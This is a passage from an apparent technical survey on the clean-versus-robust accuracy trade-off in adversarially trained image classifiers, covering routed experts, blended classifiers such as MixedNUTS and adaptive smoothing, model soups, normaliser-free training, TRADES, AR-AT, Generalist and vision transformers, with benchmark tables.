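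*Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) describes a system that passes an input to other specialists when the current group of models disagrees about it. The paper acknowledges that an attack could evade this by making the models agree on a wrong answer. It assumes the attacker can only query the system, and it does not claim that its results guarantee protection against attacks on the routing. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) describes a similar router outside vision, for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. This router examines each node together with its neighbours for signs of tampering and is meant to activate only robust experts.

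Routers can also reduce accuracy during training. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* reports that clean and robust accuracy both dropped suddenly between epochs 80 and 90 of adversarial training because the router had begun sending attacked images to a different expert that was still weak. Adding a loss that stabilizes the router's second choice of expert raised accuracy under PGD from 53.74% to 69.09% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

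The most informative test of a learned router comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*. They start from one network robust to $\ell_1$ attacks, with weights $\theta_1$, and one robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with weights $\theta_2$, and train a curve of networks between them:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

Only $\omega$, which bends the curve, changes in this stage. Networks at different points on the curve have different strengths, and Zhang and Wang pick the best ones for clean, $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ inputs as experts. The finished system keeps four versions of each of three layers and shares everything else. Each of these three layers has a router that selects one version.

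They then attacked the router and the $\ell_1$ expert together, trying to steer images to that expert and make it misclassify them while staying within the $\ell_\infty$ budget. They repeated the test with more and less specialised experts. In the table, the tolerance is how many points an expert's accuracy on its worst perturbation type may fall below that of the best network on the curve.

| Dataset | Tolerance | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | Joint attack on router and expert |
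|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 58.34% | 19.71% | 14.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 61.28% | 21.45% | 9.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 62.73% | 22.29% | 9.74% |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 | 73.58% | 41.96% | 38.18% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5 | 73.86% | 42.85% | 31.79% |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 | 73.84% | 47.53% | 15.67% |

More specialised experts made the system much less robust, even though it appeared more robust under AutoAttack. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by almost 32 points at the loosest setting. This is a reason to distrust any routed network tested only against standard attacks.

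The routed network may not beat a network without a router under the joint attack, the strictest setting. Under AutoAttack, single-path MSD reached 38.20% accuracy for $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet-100 and 17.63% on CIFAR-100. The routed network scored higher on both, but under the joint attack its accuracy was level with MSD's on ImageNet-100 and three points lower on CIFAR-100. On clean images, it kept an advantage of about 3.7 points on each dataset.

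Zhang and Wang therefore recommend a tolerance of 2, which admits only experts with reasonable robustness to every type of attack. The clean branch of a network with dual batch normalisation has almost no robustness, so it would fail this requirement.

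## Can the two branches be blended instead of chosen between?

A gate can send an image to the wrong branch, and an attacker can search for images that cause this error. A blend always uses both branches. Let $w$ be the weight of the robust branch, so that $w=0$ gives the clean branch alone and $w=1$ the robust branch alone. If $w$ is the same for every image, the network does not need to identify the input type. Gated Batch Normalisation also blends its branches, but its gates set new weights for each image, so it still depends on recognising the input type.

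Researchers have blended the two branches in the normalisation layers, in the separately trained parameters, and in the final outputs.

### Blending inside the normalisation layers

Each pair of normalisation layers can pass on a weighted average of its two outputs. At test time a batch normalisation layer multiplies every activation $z$ in a channel by a fixed slope $s$ and adds a fixed number $t$. With subscripts $c$ and $a$ for the clean and adversarial layers, the average is

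$$(1-w)(s_c z+t_c)+w(s_a z+t_a) = \big[(1-w)s_c+w s_a\big]\,z+\big[(1-w)t_c+w t_a\big].$$

This is a single ordinary layer with an averaged slope and an averaged offset, so the blended network is no slower than either branch.

However, the rest of the network is not linear. Suppose the clean layer outputs 2 and the robust layer outputs −2, and the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, as it does in most image networks. Averaging before that step gives 0, and averaging after it gives 1. Such differences build up from layer to layer, and the network at an intermediate $w$ was never trained.

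Wang and colleagues tried this on ImageNet with the ResNet-26 they had trained at a budget of 8/255. They also tried blending only a random subset of layers. Neither version did as well as running the whole network twice, once through each branch, and averaging the two sets of class scores.

Even averaging the scores gave a poor trade-off. At $w=0.9$ the network had 57.08% clean accuracy and 6.27% accuracy under APGD-CE. Compared with the clean branch alone, its accuracy was more than 12 points lower on clean images and about 6 points higher on attacked ones. Wang and colleagues instead proposed a single-path network without normalisation layers, which reached 70.13% clean accuracy and 6.34% under APGD-CE.

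### Averaging the separate parameters

The adversarial model soups of Rebuffi and colleagues average the parameters themselves. If $\psi$ stands for everything the two branches share, and $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ for the parts trained separately, the blended network is

$$f\big(\,\cdot\,;\ \psi,\ (1-w)\,\phi_{\text{clean}}+w\,\phi_{\text{adv}}\big).$$

In the vision transformer, the two branches differ only in their classification tokens, so blending them means averaging two lists of 768 numbers. The network then runs once per image, as usual.

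Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks does not work, because the networks can store the same feature in different places and the average of two unrelated weights is usually useless. The table compares soups with two alternatives on ImageNet. One is an ensemble, which runs the same network once with each branch and averages the class probabilities. The other averages all the weights of an ordinarily trained transformer and an adversarially trained one.

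| Robust weight $w$ | Soup, clean accuracy | Ensemble, clean accuracy | Independent networks, clean accuracy | Independent networks, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.76% | 83.76% | 82.64% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 83.69% | 83.73% | 78.56% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 83.05% | 83.62% | 1.72% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 81.49% | 83.24% | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 79.74% | 82.15% | 0.21% | 0.00% |
| 0.9 | 78.63% | 79.97% | 28.72% | 8.56% |
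| 1 | 78.25% | 78.25% | 76.88% | 56.19% |

A model halfway between the two independent networks is about as accurate as guessing among 1,000 classes. The soup's clean accuracy instead falls smoothly as $w$ rises, while its robust accuracy climbs towards the robust branch's 52.19%. Soups worked equally well when built from the other duplicated parts that Rebuffi and colleagues had compared, such as the scales and offsets of layer normalisation. They suspect soups are possible because the branches share nearly all their parameters, but have no theory to support this.

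The ensemble gave a better trade-off than the soup, with higher robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, but needed two passes through the network per image. The soup did nearly as well with half the computation. The best compromises gave the adversarial token more weight than the clean one. Setting $w$ slightly outside the range from 0 to 1 also helped a little, giving 83.81% clean accuracy at $w=-0.05$ and 52.26% robust accuracy at $w=1.05$.

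A soup still loses some accuracy on each kind of input. A perfect router would match both the clean branch's 83.76% and the robust branch's 52.19%, but no setting of $w$ does.

### Networks with an adjustable trade-off

In hybrid adversarial training, the weight on the adversarial loss is fixed before training starts. As *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) points out, the network then learns one balance between clean and robust accuracy, and changing it requires retraining. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) makes the balance an input. The network receives an image and a number that sets the trade-off, and learns during training to adjust to that number. A user can then change the number at test time without retraining.

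At various settings, the adjustable network matched or outperformed networks trained specifically for each one. Its extension, OATS, also lets the user trade accuracy for speed. *SOLAR* took its pairs of normalisation layers from OATS.

Training here covers the intermediate settings, whereas a soup interpolates between two trained models. But the user sets the number for a situation, not for each image. An operator who expects an attack can raise it, but accuracy will fall on clean images that arrive in the meantime.

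### Why a confident robust classifier can outvote a fooled one

Blending the outputs works with any two classifiers, including two separate networks. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, combined a standard classifier, trained only for clean accuracy, with an adversarially trained one. For each class $i$, the blend adds the two probabilities:

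$$q_i(x) = (1-w)\,p^{\text{std}}_i(x) + w\,p^{\text{rob}}_i(x).$$

Suppose an attacked image $x'$ has the correct class $y$, and the robust classifier still gets it right. Let $m$ be its margin, the gap between its probability for $y$ and its probability for the runner-up. For any wrong class $i$,

$$q_y-q_i = (1-w)\big(p^{\text{std}}_y-p^{\text{std}}_i\big)+w\big(p^{\text{rob}}_y-p^{\text{rob}}_i\big)\ \ge\ -(1-w)+w\,m .$$

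The inequality holds because the standard classifier can do no worse than give the wrong class a probability of 1 and the right class 0. The blend therefore keeps the correct label whenever

$$m \ge \frac{1-w}{w}.$$

If the robust classifier keeps this margin on every image within the attack budget, no such attack can change the blend's label, whatever the standard classifier outputs. The required margin is 1 at $w=0.5$, 0.67 at $w=0.6$ and 0.11 at $w=0.9$. Below $w=0.5$ it exceeds 1, which no classifier can reach, so the robust classifier needs at least half the weight.

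For example, suppose $w=0.6$ and the standard classifier is certain that an attacked picture of a cat shows a dog. If the robust classifier gives 85% to cat and 10% to dog, the blend scores cat at 0.51 and dog at 0.46, and the attack fails. If the robust classifier gives 70% to cat and 20% to dog, the scores are 0.42 and 0.52, and the attack succeeds.

The same arithmetic lets the standard classifier correct the robust classifier's mistakes on clean images. Suppose the robust classifier gives a clean image of a cat 55% for dog and 30% for cat, while the standard classifier gives it 100% for cat. The blend then scores cat at 0.58 and dog at 0.33. The formula is the same whether the standard classifier is right or has been fooled by an attacker, so blending helps only if the robust classifier's margin is usually large when it classifies an attacked image correctly and small when it mislabels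 a clean one.

Bai and colleagues measured the gap between the top two probabilities for a pair of ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, and found this pattern.

| Measure | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.28% | 83.53% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 0.00% | 40.75% |
| Average gap, clean images classified correctly | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| Average gap, clean images misclassified | 0.698 | 0.434 |
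| Average gap, attacked images classified correctly | none | 0.774 |
| Average gap, attacked images misclassified | 0.986 | 0.553 |

The difference is larger in the medians than in the averages, with the robust classifier's median gap at 0.933 on attacked images it got right and 0.378 on clean images it got wrong. At $w=0.6$, most of the first group exceeds the required gap of 0.67 and most of the second does not. As the formula predicts, the blend's accuracy under PGD rose quickly from near zero to more than 30% around $w=0.5$.

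The standard classifier, by contrast, is slightly more confident when an attack has fooled it than when it correctly classifies a clean image. This is another reason to doubt schemes like that of Lei and colleagues, which give a clean network more weight when it is more confident.

The argument also explains why Bai and colleagues average probabilities instead of raw class scores. A probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how far a fooled classifier can shift the average, while raw scores have no upper limit. In their tests, averaging probabilities gave the better trade-off. Wang and colleagues averaged raw scores, which may be one reason their two-branch blend did so poorly.

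### MixedNUTS: widening the confidence gap

Blending with a fixed weight helps only modestly when the two groups of margins overlap. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore adjusts the confidence of both classifiers before blending them, without retraining either. It sets the standard classifier's output to probability 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the rest, which removes that classifier's tendency to be most confident when fooled.

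For the robust classifier, they transformed the class scores in three steps:

1. Standardise the scores for each image, so that their mean is 0 and their variance 1.
2. Add a constant $c$ and push low scores towards zero with a smooth clamping function.
3. Raise the size of each result to a power $p$, keep its sign, and multiply it by a constant $s$.

The power contributes most to separating confident answers from hesitant ones. With $p=4$, scores of 2 and 1 become 16 and 1, so the lead grows from 1 to 15. Scores of 1 and 0.8 become 1 and 0.41, so the lead grows only from 0.2 to about 0.6. The predicted class almost never changes.

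To choose the constants, they attacked the robust classifier alone and recorded its smallest margins on 1,000 images. They then searched 512 combinations of $s$, $p$ and $c$. For each, they set $w$ so that 98.5% (99% on ImageNet) of the attacked images that the robust classifier classified correctly would keep the margin the blend requires. They kept the combination that left the fewest misclassified clean images above that margin. The attacks took about an hour for CIFAR-100, and the search then took under ten seconds on a laptop.

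The chosen weights for the robust classifier were 0.999 on CIFAR-10, 0.986 on CIFAR-100 and 0.997 on ImageNet. These weights apply to the transformed probabilities, so the standard classifier has more influence than they suggest. On CIFAR-100, the standard classifier's choice wins when the robust classifier's probability for its own choice is less than about 0.014 higher than its probability for the standard classifier's choice. So the blend behaves much like a router that follows the robust classifier unless that classifier is almost undecided. The certified system of Horváth and colleagues also used the robust network's class probabilities to choose between branches.

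The table gives results at RobustBench's usual budgets, with a version of AutoAttack adapted to the blend.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 98.50% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 91.38% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
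| ImageNet | Standard | 86.18% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | Robust | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |

MixedNUTS helps most on CIFAR-100, where it raises clean accuracy by almost eight points and lowers robust accuracy by less than one. The increase closes about half of the clean-accuracy gap between the robust and the standard classifier. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, a plain blend that didn't reshape the robust classifier's confidence reached 77.6% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy, compared with 82.8% and 41.6% for MixedNUTS, so most of the gain comes from the reshaping.

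A bare vote has no gradient, so gradient-based attacks could miss its weaknesses. Bai and colleagues therefore computed gradients on a smooth substitute for the blend, which also partly bypassed the transformation. When they left out the bypass on CIFAR-100, measured robust accuracy rose from 41.80% to 42.97%, and the gradient-free Square Attack succeeded on 12 images where the other attacks had failed, compared with none when the bypass was in place.

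The margin formula predicts the blend's robustness from attacks on the robust classifier alone. Keeping 98.5% of the robust classifier's successes should give robust accuracy of about 70.0% on CIFAR-10 and 42.0% on CIFAR-100, and keeping 99% should give 59.0% on ImageNet. The measured figures are all within half a percentage point of these predictions. This is another check on the measurements, and it makes them easier to trust than the results for gated networks, whose robustness depended on a gate that had to be attacked together with the branches.

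The main drawback is that every image passes through two complete classifiers, which doubles the number of arithmetic operations on ImageNet. A network with dual batch normalisation would also have to run twice per image, though it would need to store only one set of filters.

### Letting the weight depend on the image

A fixed weight is a compromise because the best weight is usually lower for a clean image than for an attacked one. Bai and colleagues prove that some function $w(x)$ makes the blend correct whenever either classifier is correct, provided that no image lies within the attack budget of two photographs from different classes. But their proof sets $w(x)$ by checking whether the standard classifier's label is right, which requires knowing the true label. Under the same condition, there is also a function that labels every attacked image correctly, so the theorem gives little reason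 to expect that a network can learn $w(x)$.

Adaptive smoothing trains a mixing network to estimate the blending weight, a number between 0 and 1. The network is a modified ResNet-18, based on an earlier detector of adversarial inputs, that takes internal features from two depths of both classifiers. The two classifiers stay frozen while the mixing network trains. Its loss combines the blend's classification error with the error in predicting which classifier should have priority.

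The right weight depends on what the attack targets as well as on whether the image is adversarial. When an attack targets the robust classifier alone, the standard classifier often labels the image correctly. Lo and Patel found a similar effect when they attacked images through one branch and classified them with another. In one CIFAR-10 test, the standard classifier became the better choice once the attack targeted a blend that gave the robust classifier more than 99.67% of the weight.

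An attacker can also try to lower $w(x)$ so that the standard classifier makes the decision. Bai and colleagues therefore trained mixing networks on three kinds of attack and tested each network on stronger attacks. "Hidden" in the table means the attack could not use the mixing network's gradient. The last column adds an attack that tries to lower $w(x)$.

| Dataset | Attack used to train the mixing network | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with added attack |
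|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, mixing network hidden | 92.05% | 56.63% | 40.04% | 39.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, full access | 92.07% | 57.09% | 40.02% | 39.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack's versions of PGD | 91.51% | 56.29% | 42.78% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, mixing network hidden | 83.99% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, full access | 83.96% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
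| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack's versions of PGD | 80.90% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

The mixing network is robust mainly to the kinds of attack it was trained on. On CIFAR-100, the robust classifier alone had 69.17% accuracy on clean images and 36.98% under AutoAttack. Blending with a mixing network trained on the weakest attacks lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by more than 13 points, compared with four points when the network was trained on the strongest attacks. Both blends raised clean accuracy by more than 11 points.

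The added attack made almost no difference. This is only mildly reassuring, because the ordinary attack already had access to the mixing network's gradient, and the best mixing network had trained on two of AutoAttack's four attacks. In the method's favour, Bai and colleagues report that OODRobustBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar attacks, found that a mixed classifier of this type was more robust to such attacks than its robust component.

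With stronger classifiers, adaptive smoothing reached 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 85.21% and 38.72% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, it used the same pair of classifiers as MixedNUTS and scored about two points higher on clean images but about three points lower on attacked ones, so the learned weight was not clearly better than a fixed weight with reshaped confidence.

Keeping $w(x)$ at or above a minimum $w_{\min}$ of at least one half limits the harm from a fooled mixing network. The margin formula still applies, so if the robust classifier keeps a margin of at least $(1-w_{\min})/w_{\min}$ for every perturbation within the budget, its label stands whatever the mixing network does. A higher minimum protects more images but leaves the standard classifier less room to correct mistakes.

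### Dual models in 2025 and 2026

Later work has tried to train the robust component specifically for blending. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* blends a standard mixture-of-experts network with a robust one, and keeps the robust network's weight between 0.5 and 1 for the reason derived above. Because a high weight reduces clean accuracy, the method tries to enlarge the robust network's margin so that a lower weight is enough. Training alternates between making the robust network withstand attacks and adjusting the two networks to work together. The method has the same aim as MixedNUTS, but relies on training instead of transforming the outputs afterward.

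*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) combines two classifiers that use the same features. One is an ordinary final layer, which makes fine distinctions but is easy to fool. The other assigns each image to the class with the nearest prototype, a typical set of features for that class, and is more robust but less precise. The first design built its prototypes from the labels that the ordinary layer predicted for the current batch of images. The paper concludes that this design's apparent robustness was not genuine and resulted from the ordinary layer's hard choice of label. Unlike the robust classifier in Bai and colleagues' blends, the prototype classifier in this design had no independent source of robustness, because its prototypes came from the classifier it was supposed to correct. The final design adds a second type of prototype and a learned component that mixes the two.

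## Can one path serve both kinds of input?

A single-path network processes every image in the same way, so it has no gate for an attacker to manipulate and runs only once per image. Training it is difficult because, with ordinary batch normalisation, the hybrid loss can produce a network that withstands PGD but fails under AutoAttack. Researchers have tried removing the normalisation layers, adding a term to the loss, and separating clean and adversarial images only during training.

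### Removing the normalisation layers

If batch normalisation handles a mixture of clean and adversarial images badly, a network could do without it. Wang and colleagues tested this idea with NoFrost (normaliser-free robust training). They used the hybrid loss to train a version of ResNet that other researchers had designed without normalisation layers to save memory and computing time.

Without normalisation, activations can drift or grow from one layer to the next until training fails. The normaliser-free ResNet prevents this by standardising its weights instead of its activations. If $W_{i,j}$ is the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$, the network uses

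$$\hat W_{i,j} = \gamma\,\frac{W_{i,j}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt{N}} .$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the weights leading to output $i$, $N$ is the number of those weights, and $\gamma$ is a fixed constant. (Wang and colleagues call $N$ the batch size, apparently by mistake, since the method is meant to be independent of the batch.)

Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and an output has weights 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is about 1.87, so they become −0.53, −0.27, 0 and 0.80. The new weights add up to 0, so raising all four inputs by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. Their squares add up to 1, so four unrelated inputs with a variance of 1 give an output with a variance of 1. This keeps the activations in a stable range without computing statistics from them, so there are no statistics for a mix of clean and adversarial inputs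 to distort.

The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 8/255. The momentum attack is a version of PGD that carries part of each step into the next.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Momentum attack | AutoAttack, fast version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.06% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Hybrid loss, batch normalisation | 59.28% | 13.57% | 10.28% | 6.23% |
| TRADES, batch normalisation | 49.25% | 14.80% | 12.97% | 6.66% |
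| NoFrost | 74.06% | 22.45% | 36.11% | 9.36% |

NoFrost loses only 2 points of clean accuracy, while the batch-normalised network loses almost 17. But neither network is very robust, since an attacker can make about 87% of NoFrost's correct answers wrong, and about 89% of the other network's. These figures understate the vulnerability, because the fast version of AutoAttack leaves out two of its four attacks.

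Rebuffi and colleagues object that removing batch normalisation "negatively affects the robustness against stronger attacks". They give no figures and refer to a discussion in NoFrost's code repository, but their own experiments make the objection plausible. Their networks with group and layer normalisation also avoided batch statistics, yet still lost their robustness under the hybrid loss. The table also shows that the momentum attack was slightly stronger than plain PGD against both batch-normalised networks trained on adversarial images, but almost 14 points weaker against NoFrost. NoFrost's measured robustness therefore depends heavily on the details of the attack, and a better search might lower it further.

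The 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel compared average 73.12% clean accuracy, about the same as NoFrost, but average 46.69% robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack. The attack budget was 4/255, which makes robustness much easier to achieve. Still, even VGG13, an early network and the weakest architecture tested in *EasyRobust* (2025), reached 23.08% at that budget. NoFrost is better described as an accurate classifier with a little robustness than as a robust classifier.

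The normaliser-free design was more useful when the training images were more varied. Wang and colleagues trained one network on a mixture of clean images, adversarial images and two kinds of strongly augmented images. With batch normalisation, training on this mixture gave worse results in most of their tests than training on each kind separately. A normaliser-free ResNet-26 trained on the same mixture was more accurate than every other method they compared, both on sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted photographs and under the two attacks they tried.

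### A loss that ties the two outputs together

Another approach is to make the network respond to an adversarial image much as it responds to the original. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of class probabilities, $p$ and $q$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If a network gives a clean picture a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, and an attack changes these to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23. If the attack changes them to 10% and 90% instead, the divergence is 1.76. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 4.93 for their ResNet-26 trained with the hybrid loss and batch normalisation, 3.00 for NoFrost and 1.12 for dual batch normalisation.

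The hybrid loss measures only classification error on each kind of image, so it does not directly limit this divergence. Zhang and colleagues added the divergence to the loss of a ResNet-18 with a single set of batch normalisation layers. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%. Both resulting accuracies are higher than those of the robust branch in their network with dual batch normalisation. The result supports their two-task hypothesis, because robustness improved while the statistics stayed mixed. But the single path was about 25 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the dual network's clean branch.

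Zhang and colleagues noted that their loss resembles TRADES, an older method and one of the standard baselines in the field. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived TRADES by splitting a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across a nearby decision boundary. A classifier with 84% clean accuracy and 48% robust accuracy has a natural error of 16% and a boundary error of 36%.

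TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

$p_\theta(x)$ is the network's set of class probabilities for $x$. The first term trains the network to classify clean images. The second penalises any change in its output under perturbations within the budget, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. As *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) explains, the training attack takes a few gradient steps on the divergence. It therefore searches for the perturbation that changes the output most, regardless of the correct label. Zhang and colleagues' version also has a classification term for the adversarial image, which TRADES leaves out.

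Raising $\beta$ usually improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. *Generalist* (Wang and Wang, 2023) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got 87.88% clean accuracy and 40.32% accuracy under AutoAttack with $\beta = 1$, compared with 83.91% and 48.20% with $\beta = 6$.

Consistency alone is not enough, because a network that gave every image the same output would be perfectly consistent. Waseda and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they trained a network to keep its internal representation of an image (the list of numbers it computes before choosing a class) the same under attack. The clean and adversarial representations had a cosine similarity of 0.9985, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This was the highest among the methods they compared, including TRADES at 0.9693, but the representations of different classes were less clearly separated.

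### Separate layers in training, one path in use

Waseda and colleagues' remedy is AR-AT, their method that uses separate normalisation layers only during training. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the clean image $x$ through the auxiliary normalisation layers, which gives a class prediction and an internal representation $z$.
2. Run its adversarial version $x'$ through the main layers, which gives a second prediction and a representation $z'$.
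3. Use a small extra network $h$ to predict $z$ from $z'$.
4. Update the weights to classify both images correctly and to bring $h(z')$ closer to $z$, treating $z$ as fixed.

The loss is

$$a\,L\big(f(x'),y\big) + (1-a)\,L\big(f_{\text{aux}}(x),y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(h(z'),\,\mathrm{sg}(z)\big),$$

where $D$ is the cosine distance and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The operation sg, for "stop-gradient", leaves the value of $z$ unchanged but keeps this term from adjusting it. Without it, training could shrink the distance in two ways. It could move the adversarial representation towards the clean one, which removes the effect of the attack, or move the clean representation towards the adversarial one, which damages it. Stopping the gradient leaves only the first. The balance $a$ is the network's clean accuracy in the previous epoch, so training concentrates more on adversarial images as the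 clean ones become easy.

The extra network $h$ stabilizes training, because adversarial representations change from epoch to epoch as the attack adapts. On CIFAR-10, adding it raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 85.51% to 87.23% and left its accuracy under AutoAttack at 49.30%.

Waseda and colleagues normally discard the auxiliary layers after training, but they also tested a ResNet-18 with them. It had 92.84% clean accuracy and 1.98% under PGD-20, compared with 87.93% and 52.13% with the main layers. Discarding the auxiliary layers therefore lowers clean accuracy by about five points. In the ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained with dual batch normalisation at the same budget, the clean branch was 12 points more accurate on clean images than the robust one. The training setups differ, but the comparison suggests that AR-AT transfers much of the clean branch's advantage to the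 main layers.

The same changes also improved TRADES. Adding a classification term for adversarial images, a stopped gradient and separate normalisation layers during training raised its clean accuracy from 81.25% to 85.62%, while its robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 48.5%. When Waseda and colleagues removed only the separate normalisation, clean accuracy fell to 80.90% but robust accuracy rose to 49.93%.

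### Training two networks and merging them

Generalist separates the two tasks further. Wang and Wang train two complete networks of the same design, one on clean images with weights $\theta_c$ and one on adversarial images with weights $\theta_a$. A third set of weights, $\theta$, follows a running average of both. After each training step,

$$\theta \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta + 0.001\,\big[w\,\theta_a + (1-w)\,\theta_c\big].$$

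From epoch 75, the procedure copies $\theta$ into both networks every five epochs, and each continues training from there. In the best schedule, $w$ stays at 1 until epoch 80 and then falls steadily to 0 at epoch 120. The merged network starts as an average of the adversarially trained network and takes in more of the clean one towards the end. Only the merged network remains after training, and it is no larger than either of the others.

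Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually produces a network that performs much worse than either, as Rebuffi and colleagues found with their transformers. Generalist probably avoids this because its regular copying keeps the two sets of weights close together. Wang and Wang also prove that the merged network's error falls as the two learners improve, but the proof assumes convex losses, which deep networks do not have.

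The table compares both methods against adversarial training and TRADES on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For the wide network, Waseda and colleagues use WideResNet-34-10, while Wang and Wang use the slightly shallower WideResNet-32-10.

| Source | Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide network, clean | Wide network, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseda and colleagues | Adversarial training | 83.77% | 42.42% | 86.06% | 46.26% |
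| Waseda and colleagues | TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% | 84.33% | 51.75% |
| Waseda and colleagues | AR-AT | 87.82% | 49.02% | 90.89% | 50.77% |
| Waseda and colleagues | AR-AT with weight averaging | 86.44% | 50.28% | 90.06% | 54.03% |
| Wang and Wang | Adversarial training | 84.32% | 44.37% | 87.32% | 46.11% |
| Wang and Wang | TRADES | 83.91% | 48.20% | 85.11% | 52.19% |
| Wang and Wang | Generalist | 89.09% | 46.07% | 91.03% | 52.91% |

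Both methods gain about five or six points of clean accuracy over TRADES at similar robustness, which is more than changing $\beta$ can achieve. Wang and Wang report that when TRADES was tuned to match Generalist's clean accuracy of 89%, its accuracy under one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD fell to 30%, compared with about 46% for Generalist.

Wang and Wang's figures are probably somewhat too high, because they chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images. This may also explain why their result for the plain hybrid loss contradicts that of Zhang and colleagues. Wang and Wang measured 40.06% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with equal weights on clean and adversarial images, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 7.03% for the same kind of network at the same budget. Rebuffi and colleagues saw robustness collapse during hybrid training on ImageNet, so a checkpoint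 saved before such a collapse could score far higher than one saved at the end.

*Generalist++* (2025) extends the method to three learners, one each for clean images, attacks under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and attacks under an $\ell_2$ budget. Like the original method, it merges the learners into one network, so it doesn't need the gates that earlier networks required to handle several attack types.

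### How far has the trade-off narrowed?

The largest recent gains have come from bigger networks, more data and longer training, with TRADES as the loss. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on real photographs mixed with images generated by a diffusion model. The table compares their largest network, ViT-L/2, with the best earlier single-path networks they list and with MixedNUTS, all at a budget of 8/255. MixedNUTS blends two classifiers and uses those earlier networks as its robust half.

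| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier single path | 93.27% | 71.07% | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| MixedNUTS, two networks | 95.19% | 69.71% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ViT-L/2, single path | 95.76% | 74.97% | 82.45% | 44.07% |

On CIFAR-10, the single transformer is more accurate on clean images and more robust than the blend. On CIFAR-100, it is 0.6 points less accurate on clean images but 2.3 points more robust. It is also more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than the clean branch of Zhang and colleagues' much smaller ResNet-18. Most of what MixedNUTS gained is now available without a second network, though blending could presumably improve the transformer's clean accuracy too.

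The generated images matter more than the architecture. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs on real CIFAR-10 images alone, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under 40 steps of PGD. When 90% of the training images were generated, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. Longer training also raised ViT-L/2's accuracy under AutoAttack, from 72.17% after 2,000 epochs to 74.97% after 10,000.

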